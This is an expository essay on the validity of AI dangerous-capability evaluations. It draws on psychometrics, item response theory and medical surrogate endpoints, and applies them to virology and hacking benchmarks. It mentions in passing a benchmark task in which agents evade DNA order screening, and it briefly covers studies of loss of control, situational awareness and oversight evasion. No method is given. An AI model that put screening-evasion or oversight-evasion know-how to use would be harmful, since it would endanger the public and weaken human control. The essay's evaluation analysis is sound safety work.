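Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no linear relation, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly.) That result is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety requires more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition. In their example, X also correlates at 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career aims or social class. A test of ambition should correlate with career aims, so these results make it hard to argue that X measures ambition.

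Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that connects a trait to observations and to other traits its nomological network. Some of these laws must involve things people can observe. A failed prediction is evidence against the test or the theory behind it, but doesn't show which is wrong. Even when predictions succeed, the construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

For practical skill in virology, the network might include the predictions that virologists outscore other biologists and that a model trained without virology papers scores lower in virology but not in hacking. Cronbach and Meehl cite similar evidence from the psychologist Porteus, whose maze test detected effects of brain operations that ordinary verbal tests missed. Evaluators can also check the effects of coaching. If practice questions raise a model's score but not its performance on other virology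 work, the score has become a poor measure of virology skill.

Experts averaged only 22.1 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which raises some doubt about its construct validity because they presumably have the skill it is meant to measure. The marking may partly explain the low average. In SecureBio's multiple-response format, an answer counts only if it includes every correct option. Someone who judges each of five options correctly three times out of four would get just 24 per cent of such questions right. Experts could therefore know the subject well and still score low, and a model that beats them may do so partly because it checks options more consistently.

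Validation also requires some agreement about the construct. If one biologist thinks virology skill is mainly manual technique and another thinks it is mainly diagnosing failed experiments, the same data may persuade only the second that a written test measures virology skill. Even psychologists have often skipped this work. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* argues that few researchers have used nomological networks to quantify validity, and that the validity of many popular measures is unknown as a result.

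### Convergent and discriminant evidence

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out part of this reasoning in a table called the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and correlate all the results. Tests of the same trait should agree even when their methods differ (convergent evidence), and they should agree more closely than tests of different traits do (discriminant evidence).

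Suppose evaluators test a large group of models on virology and hacking, using both question sets and agent tasks in each field. The correlations below are invented.

| | Virology questions | Hacking questions | Virology agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hacking questions** | 0.30 | | |
| **Virology agent tasks** | 0.65 | 0.15 | |
| **Hacking agent tasks** | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The two virology tests correlate at 0.65 despite their different formats, and so do the two hacking tests. Tests that share only a format correlate at 0.30, and tests that share neither subject nor format correlate at 0.15. This is good evidence that virology skill and hacking skill are separate and that both formats detect them.

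A simple model produces these figures. Let the differences between models' scores on each test come from four independent sources: general ability (15 per cent of the variance), skill in the subject (50 per cent), skill with the format (15 per cent) and chance (20 per cent). The correlation between two tests is then the sum of the shares that they have in common:

same subject, different format: 0.15 + 0.50 = 0.65
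same format, different subject: 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30
neither: 0.15

Suppose instead that general ability accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in scores, subject and format for 6 per cent each, and chance for 8 per cent. The two virology tests now correlate at 0.86, so the convergent evidence looks better than before. But virology and hacking tests in the same format also correlate at 0.86, and tests that share neither subject nor format correlate at 0.80. An evaluator who checked only whether the virology tests agreed would report a success, although nearly all of the agreement came from general ability, which the hacking tests also measure. With general ability statistically removed, the correlation between the two virology tests falls to 0.30.

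AI models seem closer to the second case. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Apart from summarization, tests of different capabilities often correlated as strongly as tests of the same one. One underlying ability predicted models' answers to knowledge and reasoning questions about as well as two did. In a subset of the benchmarks, format predicted agreement between tests more strongly than subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Tests that used an AI model to mark free answers formed a particularly distinct group.

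*BenchMIRT* (2026), by the non-profit AI laboratory Ai2, analyzed the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. One of these, WMDP, is a dangerous capability evaluation made up of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ai2 gave models higher WMDP scores for knowing less, and these scores correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning. This means that the models that knew most about hazardous subjects were, with few exceptions, the best reasoners.

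Cronbach and Meehl show how to use such a figure to set a lower bound on the irrelevant variance in a test. If a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with arithmetic, then at least 0.40², or 16 per cent, of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. The same calculation for WMDP gives 79 per cent. Hardly anyone would define hazardous knowledge as independent of general reasoning, though, so this result shows how little WMDP distinguishes the two but does not prove that it is a bad test. Ai2's set also contained mainly tests of reasoning and refusal, so a separate biological ability had little chance to show up. All the models dated from March 2025 or earlier.

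A model can be skilled at virology even if virology scores correlate highly with general ability, since a model that is good at everything may well be good at virology. Correlations compare models with one another, whereas a capability threshold concerns the level one model has reached. The correlation does, however, undermine the claim that a rising virology score reveals a change specific to virology. Developers could test that claim by removing hazardous biology knowledge from one version of a model and leaving everything else unchanged. If only the biology score fell, they would have discriminant evidence that comparisons of ordinary models cannot provide.

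### From a valid test to a valid argument

Samuel Messick, writing mainly in the 1980s and 1990s, argued that the kinds of validity should be treated as evidence for a single judgement about whether a particular interpretation and use of a score is justified, rather than as separate requirements. On this view, the Virology Capabilities Test could be valid for ranking models but not for ruling out dangerous capabilities. Messick also counted the consequences of using a test as evidence about validity. For instance, basing a capability threshold on one benchmark gives a developer a reason to keep that score low without reducing the danger.

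Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 for a narrower definition, under which a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in scores, regardless of how people use the results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, presents this "realist condition" alongside the nomological network. The condition is useful for AI because test scores can correlate with other measures as expected even when something other than the named ability causes the scores.

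Michael Kane's argument-based approach made Messick's programme more practical. The tester writes out every inference between a performance and a decision, then looks for evidence about each, starting with the most doubtful. The table applies four of Kane's inferences to two kinds of evaluation.

| Inference | Virology question set | Hacking agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: the mark reflects the performance | Experts agree on the answers | The checker accepts only attacks that work |
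| Generalization: similar tasks would give a similar score | Results hold on new questions | Results hold on new software flaws |
| Extrapolation: the score reflects ability outside the test | High scorers also give good help with laboratory work | High scorers also break into defended systems |
| Decision: that ability justifies the action | The help would matter to the attackers of concern | The attacks would matter despite patches and defenders |

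Strong evidence for one inference cannot make up for a lack of evidence for another. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) makes a similar point by multiplying the share of valid signal kept at each stage of an evaluation. If an evaluation keeps 70 per cent when it generates tasks, 80 per cent when it simulates users and 75 per cent when it marks the results, it keeps at most 42 per cent overall. Caban offers this as a heuristic, and few evaluations publish enough to estimate these percentages. Even scoring can fail badly. Caban cites an examination of ten agent benchmarks in which seven had flawed tasks, and agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of one set of airline booking tasks.

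*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) adapts this tradition to AI. Its framework starts from the claim being made, which may concern a criterion that can be measured directly, such as accuracy on algebra questions from a certain textbook, or an abstract construct, such as mathematical reasoning. High marks on olympiad problems support the algebra claim fairly well but support a claim of human-level reasoning much less. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) reduces the framework to three questions for policymakers: what is the claim, what did the developer test, and do the two match?

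Under this framework, the claim that Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent on the virology test would require little evidence beyond sound marking. The claim that the model has practical virology skill would require the content, convergent and discriminant evidence described here. Evidence about the test alone could not support the claim that the model could significantly help novices to cause a catastrophe, because that claim is also about people and events.

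Uuk and colleagues used this framework in their October 2026 review of loss-of-control studies. They rated construct, content and external validity (whether a result holds in other settings) but left out criterion validity, because no accepted case of the outcome exists to serve as a standard. Overall, they found it "weakly implausible" that models have situational awareness, meaning knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. The study with the strongest methods provided evidence against it, and the two studies with positive findings could not separate self-knowledge from memorized text. The verdict depended on judgement, since stricter scoring changed it to "highly implausible" and more generous scoring could have changed it to "weakly plausible".

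### How much of the pathway the biology tests cover

Content evidence shows whether a test's tasks fairly represent the work they stand for. According to Cronbach and Meehl, testers should ideally define the full set of relevant tasks and sample from it systematically. Hacking tests come closer to this ideal than virology tests because evaluators can sample from public lists of software flaws, although some of the flaws most useful to an attacker are not yet on any list. No comparable list covers the problems that arise in making a biological weapon, and SecureBio deliberately leaves overtly hazardous material out of its virology test.

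Public benchmarks have their largest gap in loss of control. Caban cites a study that sorted 194,955 questions from public benchmarks by the capabilities named in the EU's AI rules. None tested evasion of human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Developers and researchers test for some of these capabilities in specialized experiments, but outsiders have few common benchmarks for comparing models.

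*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) criticizes studies for looking mainly at access to information, which is only an early part of the path to a biological attack. It uses a published description of that path, in which a person forms an intention and an idea, turns the idea into data such as a genome, makes a live agent from the data, grows and tests it, and releases it. The table shows roughly where two later tests fall on this path.

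| Stage | Virology Capabilities Test | ABC-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and idea | Nothing | Nothing |
| Biological data | Nothing directly | Nothing directly; the tasks supply a sequence |
| Live agent | Questions about laboratory problems | DNA design, evasion of order screening, robot code |
| Growth and testing | Questions about laboratory problems | Nothing |
| Release | Nothing | Nothing |

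Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 posed no immediate risk. That judgement is now out of date, because it came before models outscored virologists on practical questions. They also called for analysis of the whole chain of steps that leads to harm, and most of that work has not been done.

Epoch AI criticized the individual tests in June 2025. Many WMDP questions resembled a science quiz. In ProtocolQA, another common benchmark, the model has to find errors that the test's designers inserted into published laboratory protocols, although an attacker could simply look up the correct version. Epoch considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative because it targets know-how that is hard to find in print. Even so, it thought that a poor score on such benchmarks was a good sign of low added risk while a good score was highly ambiguous. (The first half holds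 only if testers have drawn out the model's best performance.)

Sceptics argue that making a weapon takes hands-on skill and a well-equipped laboratory that is hard to acquire unnoticed. Both objections also remained largely untested. Epoch thought the objection about hands-on skill might be somewhat overstated. It still judged Anthropic largely right to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because the evidence could not rule out the danger.

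ABC-Bench partly answers this criticism. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes the ability to manipulate viral DNA as a crucial step in the pathway, and the benchmark asks agents to do parts of that work with software. In one task, agents design DNA fragments that will join into a given sequence. Another task is the test of evading order screening that Anthropic runs on its models. In the third, agents write code for a laboratory robot that joins DNA. The benchmark's designers state that the three tasks leave steps out and that later versions could add more.

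The designers also checked one task physically. In three experiments, an OpenAI model wrote scripts for a real robot, and each time the robot produced DNA with the expected sequence. A person photographed the equipment, loaded the scripts and passed error messages back to the model. *ABC-Bench* reports that the success rate was higher than in simulation, probably because the model did not always check its work in the simulated runs. The experiments are direct evidence for Kane's extrapolation inference, but only for a harmless commercial kit. The designers did no such check for the screening task.

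Human experts averaged 33 per cent on fragment design, 22 per cent on evading screening and 20 per cent on the robot task, while the best models scored 100 per cent on fragment design and the robot task. But some of the experts' mistakes were in programming rather than biology. Because the tasks measure both skills together, part of the models' lead may come from programming skill. The lead should therefore not be read as superior biological knowledge, although a novice with a coding assistant might benefit from the combination of programming and biology skills.

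Neither test covers the use of specialized AI tools for biological design. RAND, an American research organization, has assessed whether seven leading agents could choose a suitable tool for a given task, and examined how the agents used two of these tools.

### Structure: whether the questions belong together

A total score makes most sense if the questions all measure one underlying ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examined this for refusal and truthfulness and found that describing how 192 models answered 5,255 questions required three abilities, which gives little support to a single safety score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* examined HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, and settled on a structure with separate factors for ordinary requests, requests with added context and requests for copyrighted text. Ai2 independently found that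 the copyright questions had much less to do with safety than the others.

Whether the parts of a test should correlate depends on the construct it measures. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health that need not go together. A score for a pathway to harm is similar, because skill at one step need not imply skill at the next. An average can therefore mislead. A model with success rates of 90, 90 and 10 per cent on three necessary steps averages 63 per cent, but if the steps are independent it completes all three only 8 per cent of the time. When a virology or hacking evaluation is meant to cover a whole pathway, testers should therefore report each step separately. The steps do not need to be highly correlated, and a high correlation would not be especially reassuring.

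### Item response theory and saturated questions

Item response theory works with single questions instead of total scores. In a common version, which *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses, the probability that a model gets a question right is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ⁽ᶿ⁻ᵇ⁾).

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, *a*, sets how sharply that chance rises around this point. Multiple-choice tests often need another number, *c*, for the chance of guessing correctly, which changes the formula from *P* to *c* + (1 − *c*)*P*. A statistical program estimates all these values together from a table of which models answered which questions correctly.

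The estimates can expose faulty questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) used a simpler measure of discrimination, the correlation between success on one question and the score on all the rest. Among 567 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, one had a correlation of 0.84. A few others had correlations near zero or below, and some models that did well on the rest of the benchmark did worse on those questions. A wrong answer key or an ambiguous question could cause this. A virology test would benefit from the same check, because mistakes in writing the test would otherwise lower the scores of the most knowledgeable models.

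The formula also explains saturation. Without guessing, the information that a question provides about a model's ability is

*I* = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*),

and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information. Take 100 questions with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2. For a model with an ability of 0, each question provides 1 unit of information, and the standard error is 0.1. For a model with an ability of 3, the chance of a correct answer is 99.75 per cent, each question provides about 0.01 units, and the standard error is 1. A model with an ability of 4 would on average get only 0.2 more questions right than a model with an ability of 3. The test can show that both are far above its level, but it can hardly tell them apart.

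Benchmark saturation is widespread. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 popular benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation. It stresses that the leading models' scores can bunch together well below 100 per cent. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) reports tests of 27 models on eight biology benchmarks. WMDP's biology section was among those that showed signs of saturation. OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as virologists on a text-only version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent on the full test, so some of its questions probably still separate the leading models.

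Ellison and colleagues at RAND analyzed dual-use biology benchmarks question by question to find out what AI can do now that it could not do before. Total scores are poorly suited to this because they combine questions that every recent model gets right with those on which the newest models have improved. The analysis estimates each question's difficulty and discrimination from the models' answers, but establishing a question's relevance to weapons requires an expert's account of the pathway.

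Saturated questions may still be useful if evaluators look at *how* models solve them. Cronbach and Meehl recommended observing the process behind a score, and *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) did this with past models. The researchers, some from the UK AI Security Institute, selected questions that the three strongest earlier models had all answered correctly. They then predicted how newer models would do on harder questions, using only those models' correct solutions to the selected ones. When an AI judge compared solutions in pairs, the prediction error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that every new model matched the earlier average. In cybersecurity, hiding the models' tool use from the judge nearly quadrupled its error. The method failed when models changed in kind, which is when a developer deciding on safeguards would need it most. For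 example, judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

### Why a scale of ability is not a scale of harm

The ability scale in item response theory has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every model's ability and every question's difficulty leaves the predicted answers unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Doubling both and halving every question's discrimination also leaves the predictions unchanged. An ability of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to the questions and the other models, and evaluators cannot convert it into a number of attacks from the answers alone.

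Evidence from the test can reveal that a supposed virology score mostly reflects general reasoning, or that a question has the wrong answer key, but it can't show how much the model would help someone make a weapon. Suppose that a model with an ability of 3 raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, or that it leaves the chance at 1 per cent because novices who get past the planning stage still fail in the laboratory. The model would give the same answers in both cases, so every correlation, factor and question difficulty would be the same. Telling the two cases apart requires observing what people do with the model.

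## Surrogate endpoints: how medicine validates a stand-in for the outcome

Drug researchers also have to make decisions before they can observe the outcome they care about. A trial that waits for people to die or break a bone can take years and thousands of patients, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. This substitute measure is called a surrogate endpoint. A virology score plays the same role when a developer uses it to decide whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. Medicine has a great advantage over AI evaluation because researchers have often gone on to measure the outcome and learned whether the surrogate had predicted it.

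### The arrhythmia trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have irregular extra heartbeats, which can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm. *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies* (Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues, 2014) reports that patients with irregular heartbeats died of heart complications at almost four times the usual rate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore approved three drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, although nobody had shown that patients who took them lived longer.

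The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients, and at least one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients. Only those 1,727 entered the main experiment, where they were randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, so many more patients had died on encainide and flecainide than on placebo that the researchers stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the totals from the final analysis.

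| | Deaths on encainide or flecainide | Deaths on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Final analysis | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

In the preliminary figures, patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), or about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The drugs had improved the surrogate, the patients' heartbeats, in everyone who entered the main experiment, so a trial that measured only heartbeats would have made the drugs look successful.

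### Prentice's criteria

When can a surrogate replace the outcome in a trial? Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict answer. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Let *Z* be the treatment, *S* the surrogate's history up to time *t*, and *λ* the rate at which the outcome, such as death, occurs at that time. Prentice's two main conditions are

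*λ*(*t* | *S*, *Z*) = *λ*(*t* | *S*) and *λ*(*t* | *S*) ≠ *λ*(*t*).

The first condition is that once a patient's surrogate history is known, knowing which treatment they received does not help predict their risk of death. The second is that the surrogate itself helps predict that risk. Prentice added a technical condition to exclude treatments that change the surrogate but leave the average risk the same because the effects on risk cancel out.

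Statisticians often restate the criteria for a numerical outcome, *Y*, using four regressions:

*S* = *μ*₁ + *αZ*
*Y* = *μ*₂ + *βZ*
*Y* = *μ*₃ + *γS*
*Y* = *μ*₄ + *δZ* + *θS*

Each equation also has a random error. The treatment must affect the surrogate (*α* ≠ 0) and the outcome (*β* ≠ 0), the surrogate must predict the outcome (*γ* ≠ 0), and the treatment must have no remaining effect once the surrogate is in the equation (*δ* = 0). The coefficients satisfy

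*β* = *δ* + *θα*,

so the total effect of a treatment is the part that runs through the surrogate, *θα*, plus the part that bypasses it, *δ*. In the arrhythmia trial, the part that ran through the heartbeats should have reduced deaths. Deaths rose, so if the extra beats were harmful at all, the drugs must also have done a larger harm by another route.

Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows that the condition that nothing bypasses the surrogate is very hard to meet. Researchers wanted to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it excludes almost never kill, because otherwise screening could prevent deaths among those patients without changing the count. It also has to be narrow enough that screened and unscreened women face the same risk of death after an advanced diagnosis. Widening the definition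 to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

Even a surrogate that seems to meet the criteria may be unreliable. A trial that finds no significant bypass effect may have been too small to detect one. Researchers can instead estimate the share of the treatment effect that runs through the surrogate, (*β* − *δ*)/*β*, but Molenberghs and colleagues note that this estimate becomes unstable when the total effect is small. The surrogate and the outcome may also share a cause that the regressions omit. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports*, a 2024 guideline known as CONSORT-Surrogate, calls the criteria conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice".

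In AI, a rule-out based on a capability score assumes that a new model can add to the danger only through the ability the score measures. Developers seldom state this assumption, which is *δ* = 0.

### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call cases like the arrhythmia drugs the "surrogate paradox". The treatment improves the surrogate, and patients with a better surrogate tend to have better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

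| | Share with extra beats | Deaths among those with extra beats | Deaths among those without | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 80% | 4% | 1% | 3.4% |
| Drug | 20% | 9% | 6% | 6.6% |

The drug removes most of the extra beats, and in both groups patients without extra beats are safer. But the drug also adds five percentage points to everyone's risk, which outweighs the benefit. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that this reversal can occur even when the surrogate and the outcome are perfectly correlated.

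*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions that together exclude the paradox. For a surrogate and an outcome where higher is better, they are:

1. Within each treatment group, patients with a higher surrogate tend to have a better outcome.
2. The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, or at least nowhere downwards.
3. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treated have the better outcomes.

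The invented drug meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because patients who take it die more often whether or not they have extra beats. Researchers can check the second condition with data on the surrogate alone, but they need outcome data to check the first and third.

An AI developer could produce the same reversal. Suppose it filters hazardous biology out of a model's training data, which lowers the model's virology score and halves the chance that an attack succeeds. The developer then judges the model safe enough for anyone to download, and three times as many people attempt an attack. Expected harm (*H* = *N* × *p* × *s*) rises by half, even though a lower score does mean that any given attempt is less likely to succeed.

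### Evidence from many trials

A single trial provides one effect on the surrogate and one on the outcome, which is too little to show whether the first predicts the second. Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and others therefore developed a method that uses many trials. For patient *j* in trial *i*, the model is

*S*ᵢⱼ = *μ*ₛᵢ + *α*ᵢ*Z*ᵢⱼ + error
*Y*ᵢⱼ = *μ*ᵧᵢ + *β*ᵢ*Z*ᵢⱼ + error.

Each trial now supplies a pair, the treatment's effect on the surrogate (*α*ᵢ) and its effect on the outcome (*β*ᵢ). In the simplest version, the trial-level R² is the squared correlation between the two across trials:

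*R*² = Cov(*α*, *β*)² / (Var(*α*) × Var(*β*)).

An R² of 1 means the treatment's effect on the surrogate exactly predicts its effect on the outcome, and an R² of 0 means it does not predict it linearly at all. A separate, individual-level R² measures how strongly the surrogate and the outcome are associated among patients, after adjusting for treatment.

Researchers can use the surrogate threshold effect to judge how large an effect on the surrogate has to be to predict an effect on the outcome, which R² does not measure. The threshold is the smallest effect on the surrogate for which the prediction interval for the effect on the outcome excludes zero. It rises if the relationship is loose or if researchers have too few trials to estimate it well, and it can rise so far that no plausible drug would reach it.

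Bone density is the clearest success of this approach. In *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials*, Vilaca, Lui and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of osteoporosis drugs on hip bone density with their effects on fractures. Their analysis of spinal fractures and density after two years used 14 trials with 70,447 participants, of whom 4,402 had a fracture. The trial-level R² was 0.73 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.33 to 0.84). A drug that raises density by at least 1.43 per cent more than a placebo should also reduce spinal fractures. Even with so much data, the interval for this threshold ran from 0.31 to 2.46 per cent.

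On 19 December 2025, the FDA accepted bone density as a validated surrogate, but only for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. The project that produced the evidence began in 2013 and, by the University of Sheffield's count, drew on 52 randomised trials. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes bone density as the only surrogate fully validated under the FDA's qualification programme.

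The result applies to groups of patients. *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD* stresses that it does not show whether a particular woman's gain in density predicts whether she will break a bone.

The method fails when there are only a few trials. Molenberghs and colleagues had five trials of schizophrenia drugs and wanted to know whether a detailed symptom scale could stand in for a doctor's overall impression. They could not fit the full model with trials as the units, and a regression through five points could have greatly overstated the association. They instead counted the patients of each of the 176 treating doctors as a small trial. In one version of this analysis, the trial-level R² was about 0.5, with an interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

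### Schultzberg's version for AI products

Schultzberg (2026), of Spotify, applies this method to AI in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* The paper is about companies that constantly revise AI products, for example by rewriting a prompt or swapping the underlying model. A company can test each change offline with an evaluation, or it can run an A/B test, which gives the new version to randomly chosen users. The offline test is cheaper, and Schultzberg asks when it is good enough to justify releasing a change without the A/B test.

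Companies usually validate such evaluations by checking that an AI judge agrees with human markers, or that a benchmark ranks models as people would. The convergent evidence in the previous section is of the second kind. Neither check shows whether a *change* in the score predicts a *change* in the outcome. Each product change is therefore treated like a clinical trial, with one effect on the score and another on what users do.

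Schultzberg proves that validity at the level of individuals and validity at the level of trials are independent, using two constructed examples. In the first, a change raises the score by *d*, which is either 1 or 2 points. Each point of score changes the outcome by *c*/*d*, where *c* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, regardless of *d*. Within any one change, the outcome depends on the treatment only through the score, so Prentice's main condition holds exactly. But the total effect on the outcome is

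*d* × (*c*/*d*) = *c*,

so a rise of 2 points is no more likely to be good news than a rise of 1.

In the second example, each change shifts the score and the outcome by the same amount, so its effect on the score perfectly predicts its effect on the outcome. But each person's score is the shift plus random noise unrelated to their outcome. Knowing whether someone received the change therefore helps predict their outcome even when we already know their score, so Prentice's condition fails.

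A company that looks through its past changes may also underestimate how good its evaluation is, because both effects contain measurement error. If the errors are independent, the observed R² is the true R² multiplied by the reliability of each measurement, meaning the share of its variance that reflects real differences. In Schultzberg's example, real differences between changes have a variance of 4 on the evaluation and error adds 1, so the reliability is 4/5 = 0.8. For the outcome, the real variance and the error variance are both 0.09, so the reliability is 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 then appears as

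0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The correction subtracts the known error variances before calculating R². It assumes that the errors in the score and the outcome are independent, which may not be true if the company computes both from the same user sessions. When Schultzberg simulated errors with a correlation of 0.5, the corrected R² averaged 0.98, although the true value was still 0.6.

Schultzberg tested the rule on real data from an archive of headline experiments by the website Upworthy. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline conveyed what readers would get, and the outcome was the click rate. Across 183 changes of headline, both measurements were fairly reliable (0.93 and 0.74), yet the corrected R² was only 0.023. To keep the risk of a harmful or useless change below 10 per cent, a headline would have had to improve by 134 points on a scale where the largest possible improvement is 100.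 Under the rule, every headline therefore needed an A/B test.

This is weak evidence against AI evaluations in general, because clarity and clicks are different things and Schultzberg chose the pair partly to illustrate a precise but irrelevant measure. But it is good evidence that even a precise measure needs to be checked against outcome data, because nobody could have known from the ratings alone that the relationship was so weak.

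### The scheme applied to dangerous capabilities

Most of the scheme has an equivalent in dangerous capability evaluation.

| Clinical trials | AI products | Dangerous capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | A change to the product | The release of a new model |
| Patient | A user | A person or group who might attack |
| Trial | An A/B test of one change | A comparison of the world with and without the release |
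| Effect on the surrogate | Change in the offline score | Rise in the test score over models already available |
| Effect on the outcome | Change in what users do | Change in the number or severity of attacks |
| Class of treatments | Similar product changes | Releases with similar abilities, access and safeguards |
| Surrogate threshold effect | Improvement needed to skip the A/B test | Rise in score that predicts added harm |

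As with uplift, the relevant gain is over what attackers can already use. A drug company wants confidence that a benefit exists, so it uses the lower end of the prediction interval. But a developer seeking a rule-out needs confidence that added harm is small, so its threshold is the largest rise in score at which the upper end of the interval is still tolerable. Uncertainty makes both thresholds stricter. If the relationship between score and harm is very uncertain, even a small rise in score would prevent a rule-out.

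The table cannot supply the numbers because no release has a known effect on biological catastrophes, and the recorded number of catastrophes is zero for all of them. If an analyst enters zero as the effect of every release, the variance of *β* is zero and R² becomes zero divided by zero. Zero may also be wrong, since a release can add risk even if no catastrophe has followed. A first catastrophe would provide at most one informative pair, whereas the schizophrenia researchers struggled with five and the bone density estimate was based on 14 trials and thousands of fractures.

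An analyst might be tempted to pool whatever outcomes can be counted, such as minor misuse, across all models and years. Schultzberg shows why this can produce a false success. Take two classes of product change, within each of which the score says nothing about the outcome. One class lowers both by 3 points on average and the other raises both by 3, with a variance of 1 around each average. The pooled R² is

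9² / ((1 + 9) × (1 + 9)) = 0.81.

Test scores and AI misuse have both tended to rise as models improved and more people used them. Comparing models from 2023 with models from 2026 could therefore make almost any capability test look predictive, even one whose scores could not show which of two current models was more dangerous. Schultzberg calls comparing benchmarks across very different models the extreme case of this mistake.

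### What remains without outcome pairs

International guidelines for drug trials, which Molenberghs and colleagues quote, base the case for a surrogate on its biological plausibility, studies showing that it predicts the outcome in patients, and trials in which treatment effects on the surrogate matched effects on the outcome. For biological catastrophe, there are no trials and hardly any cases from which to learn who succeeds. The case for an AI evaluation therefore rests mostly on plausibility, which here means an argument that the tested ability lies on the causal path to harm.

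The argument that a capability evaluation predicts harm is often good, but a good argument can still be wrong. A person who cannot solve practical problems in a virology laboratory is unlikely to make a virus, and a model that helps solve them removes one obstacle. The argument for suppressing extra heartbeats was also good, and an almost fourfold difference in death rates supported it, but the drugs used to suppress them caused extra deaths in a trial. When the trial's final results appeared, nobody knew how the drugs had caused those deaths.

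Some philosophers conclude from this episode that doctors should trust statistical evidence over reasoning about mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a reply by the philosopher Holman, who argues that drug industry money biased the episode too heavily for it to justify a general preference for statistics. Holman may be right about the history, but even an accurate account of one pathway cannot show that there are no others, and a rule-out depends on there being none.

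Past failures are useful here because they suggest where to look. An evaluator can check for several of them before any catastrophe.

| How surrogates fail | Possible form in AI evaluation | What evaluators can check now |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment works by a route that bypasses the surrogate | A model with an unchanged virology score is better at planning, or easier to obtain | Tests of the other steps, and records of who has access |
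| The surrogate and the outcome share a cause | General ability raises both the score and the help given, so removing the tested facts lowers only the score | Whether people do worse with the altered model on related harmless work |
| The surrogate holds for one class of treatment only | Evaluators use a test designed for chatbots to clear agents | Whether the test still predicts harmless laboratory results for agents |
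| Measurement differs between groups | An AI judge marks one model's answers less accurately | Expert marking of a sample from each model |

The last failure can reverse a result. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a new version gives 2 percentage points more good answers than the old one, but the AI judge is 3 points less likely to recognize a good answer from the new version, so the judge's scores show a decline of 0.25 points. Running more questions would make that estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

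### Extending a surrogate to new kinds of treatment

Prentice defined a surrogate only in relation to the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a trial of drugs that lower blood pressure, but it would be a poor choice in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking records could be used to compare how well two education programmes prevent lung cancer, but not to assess a pill meant to prevent the disease in smokers.

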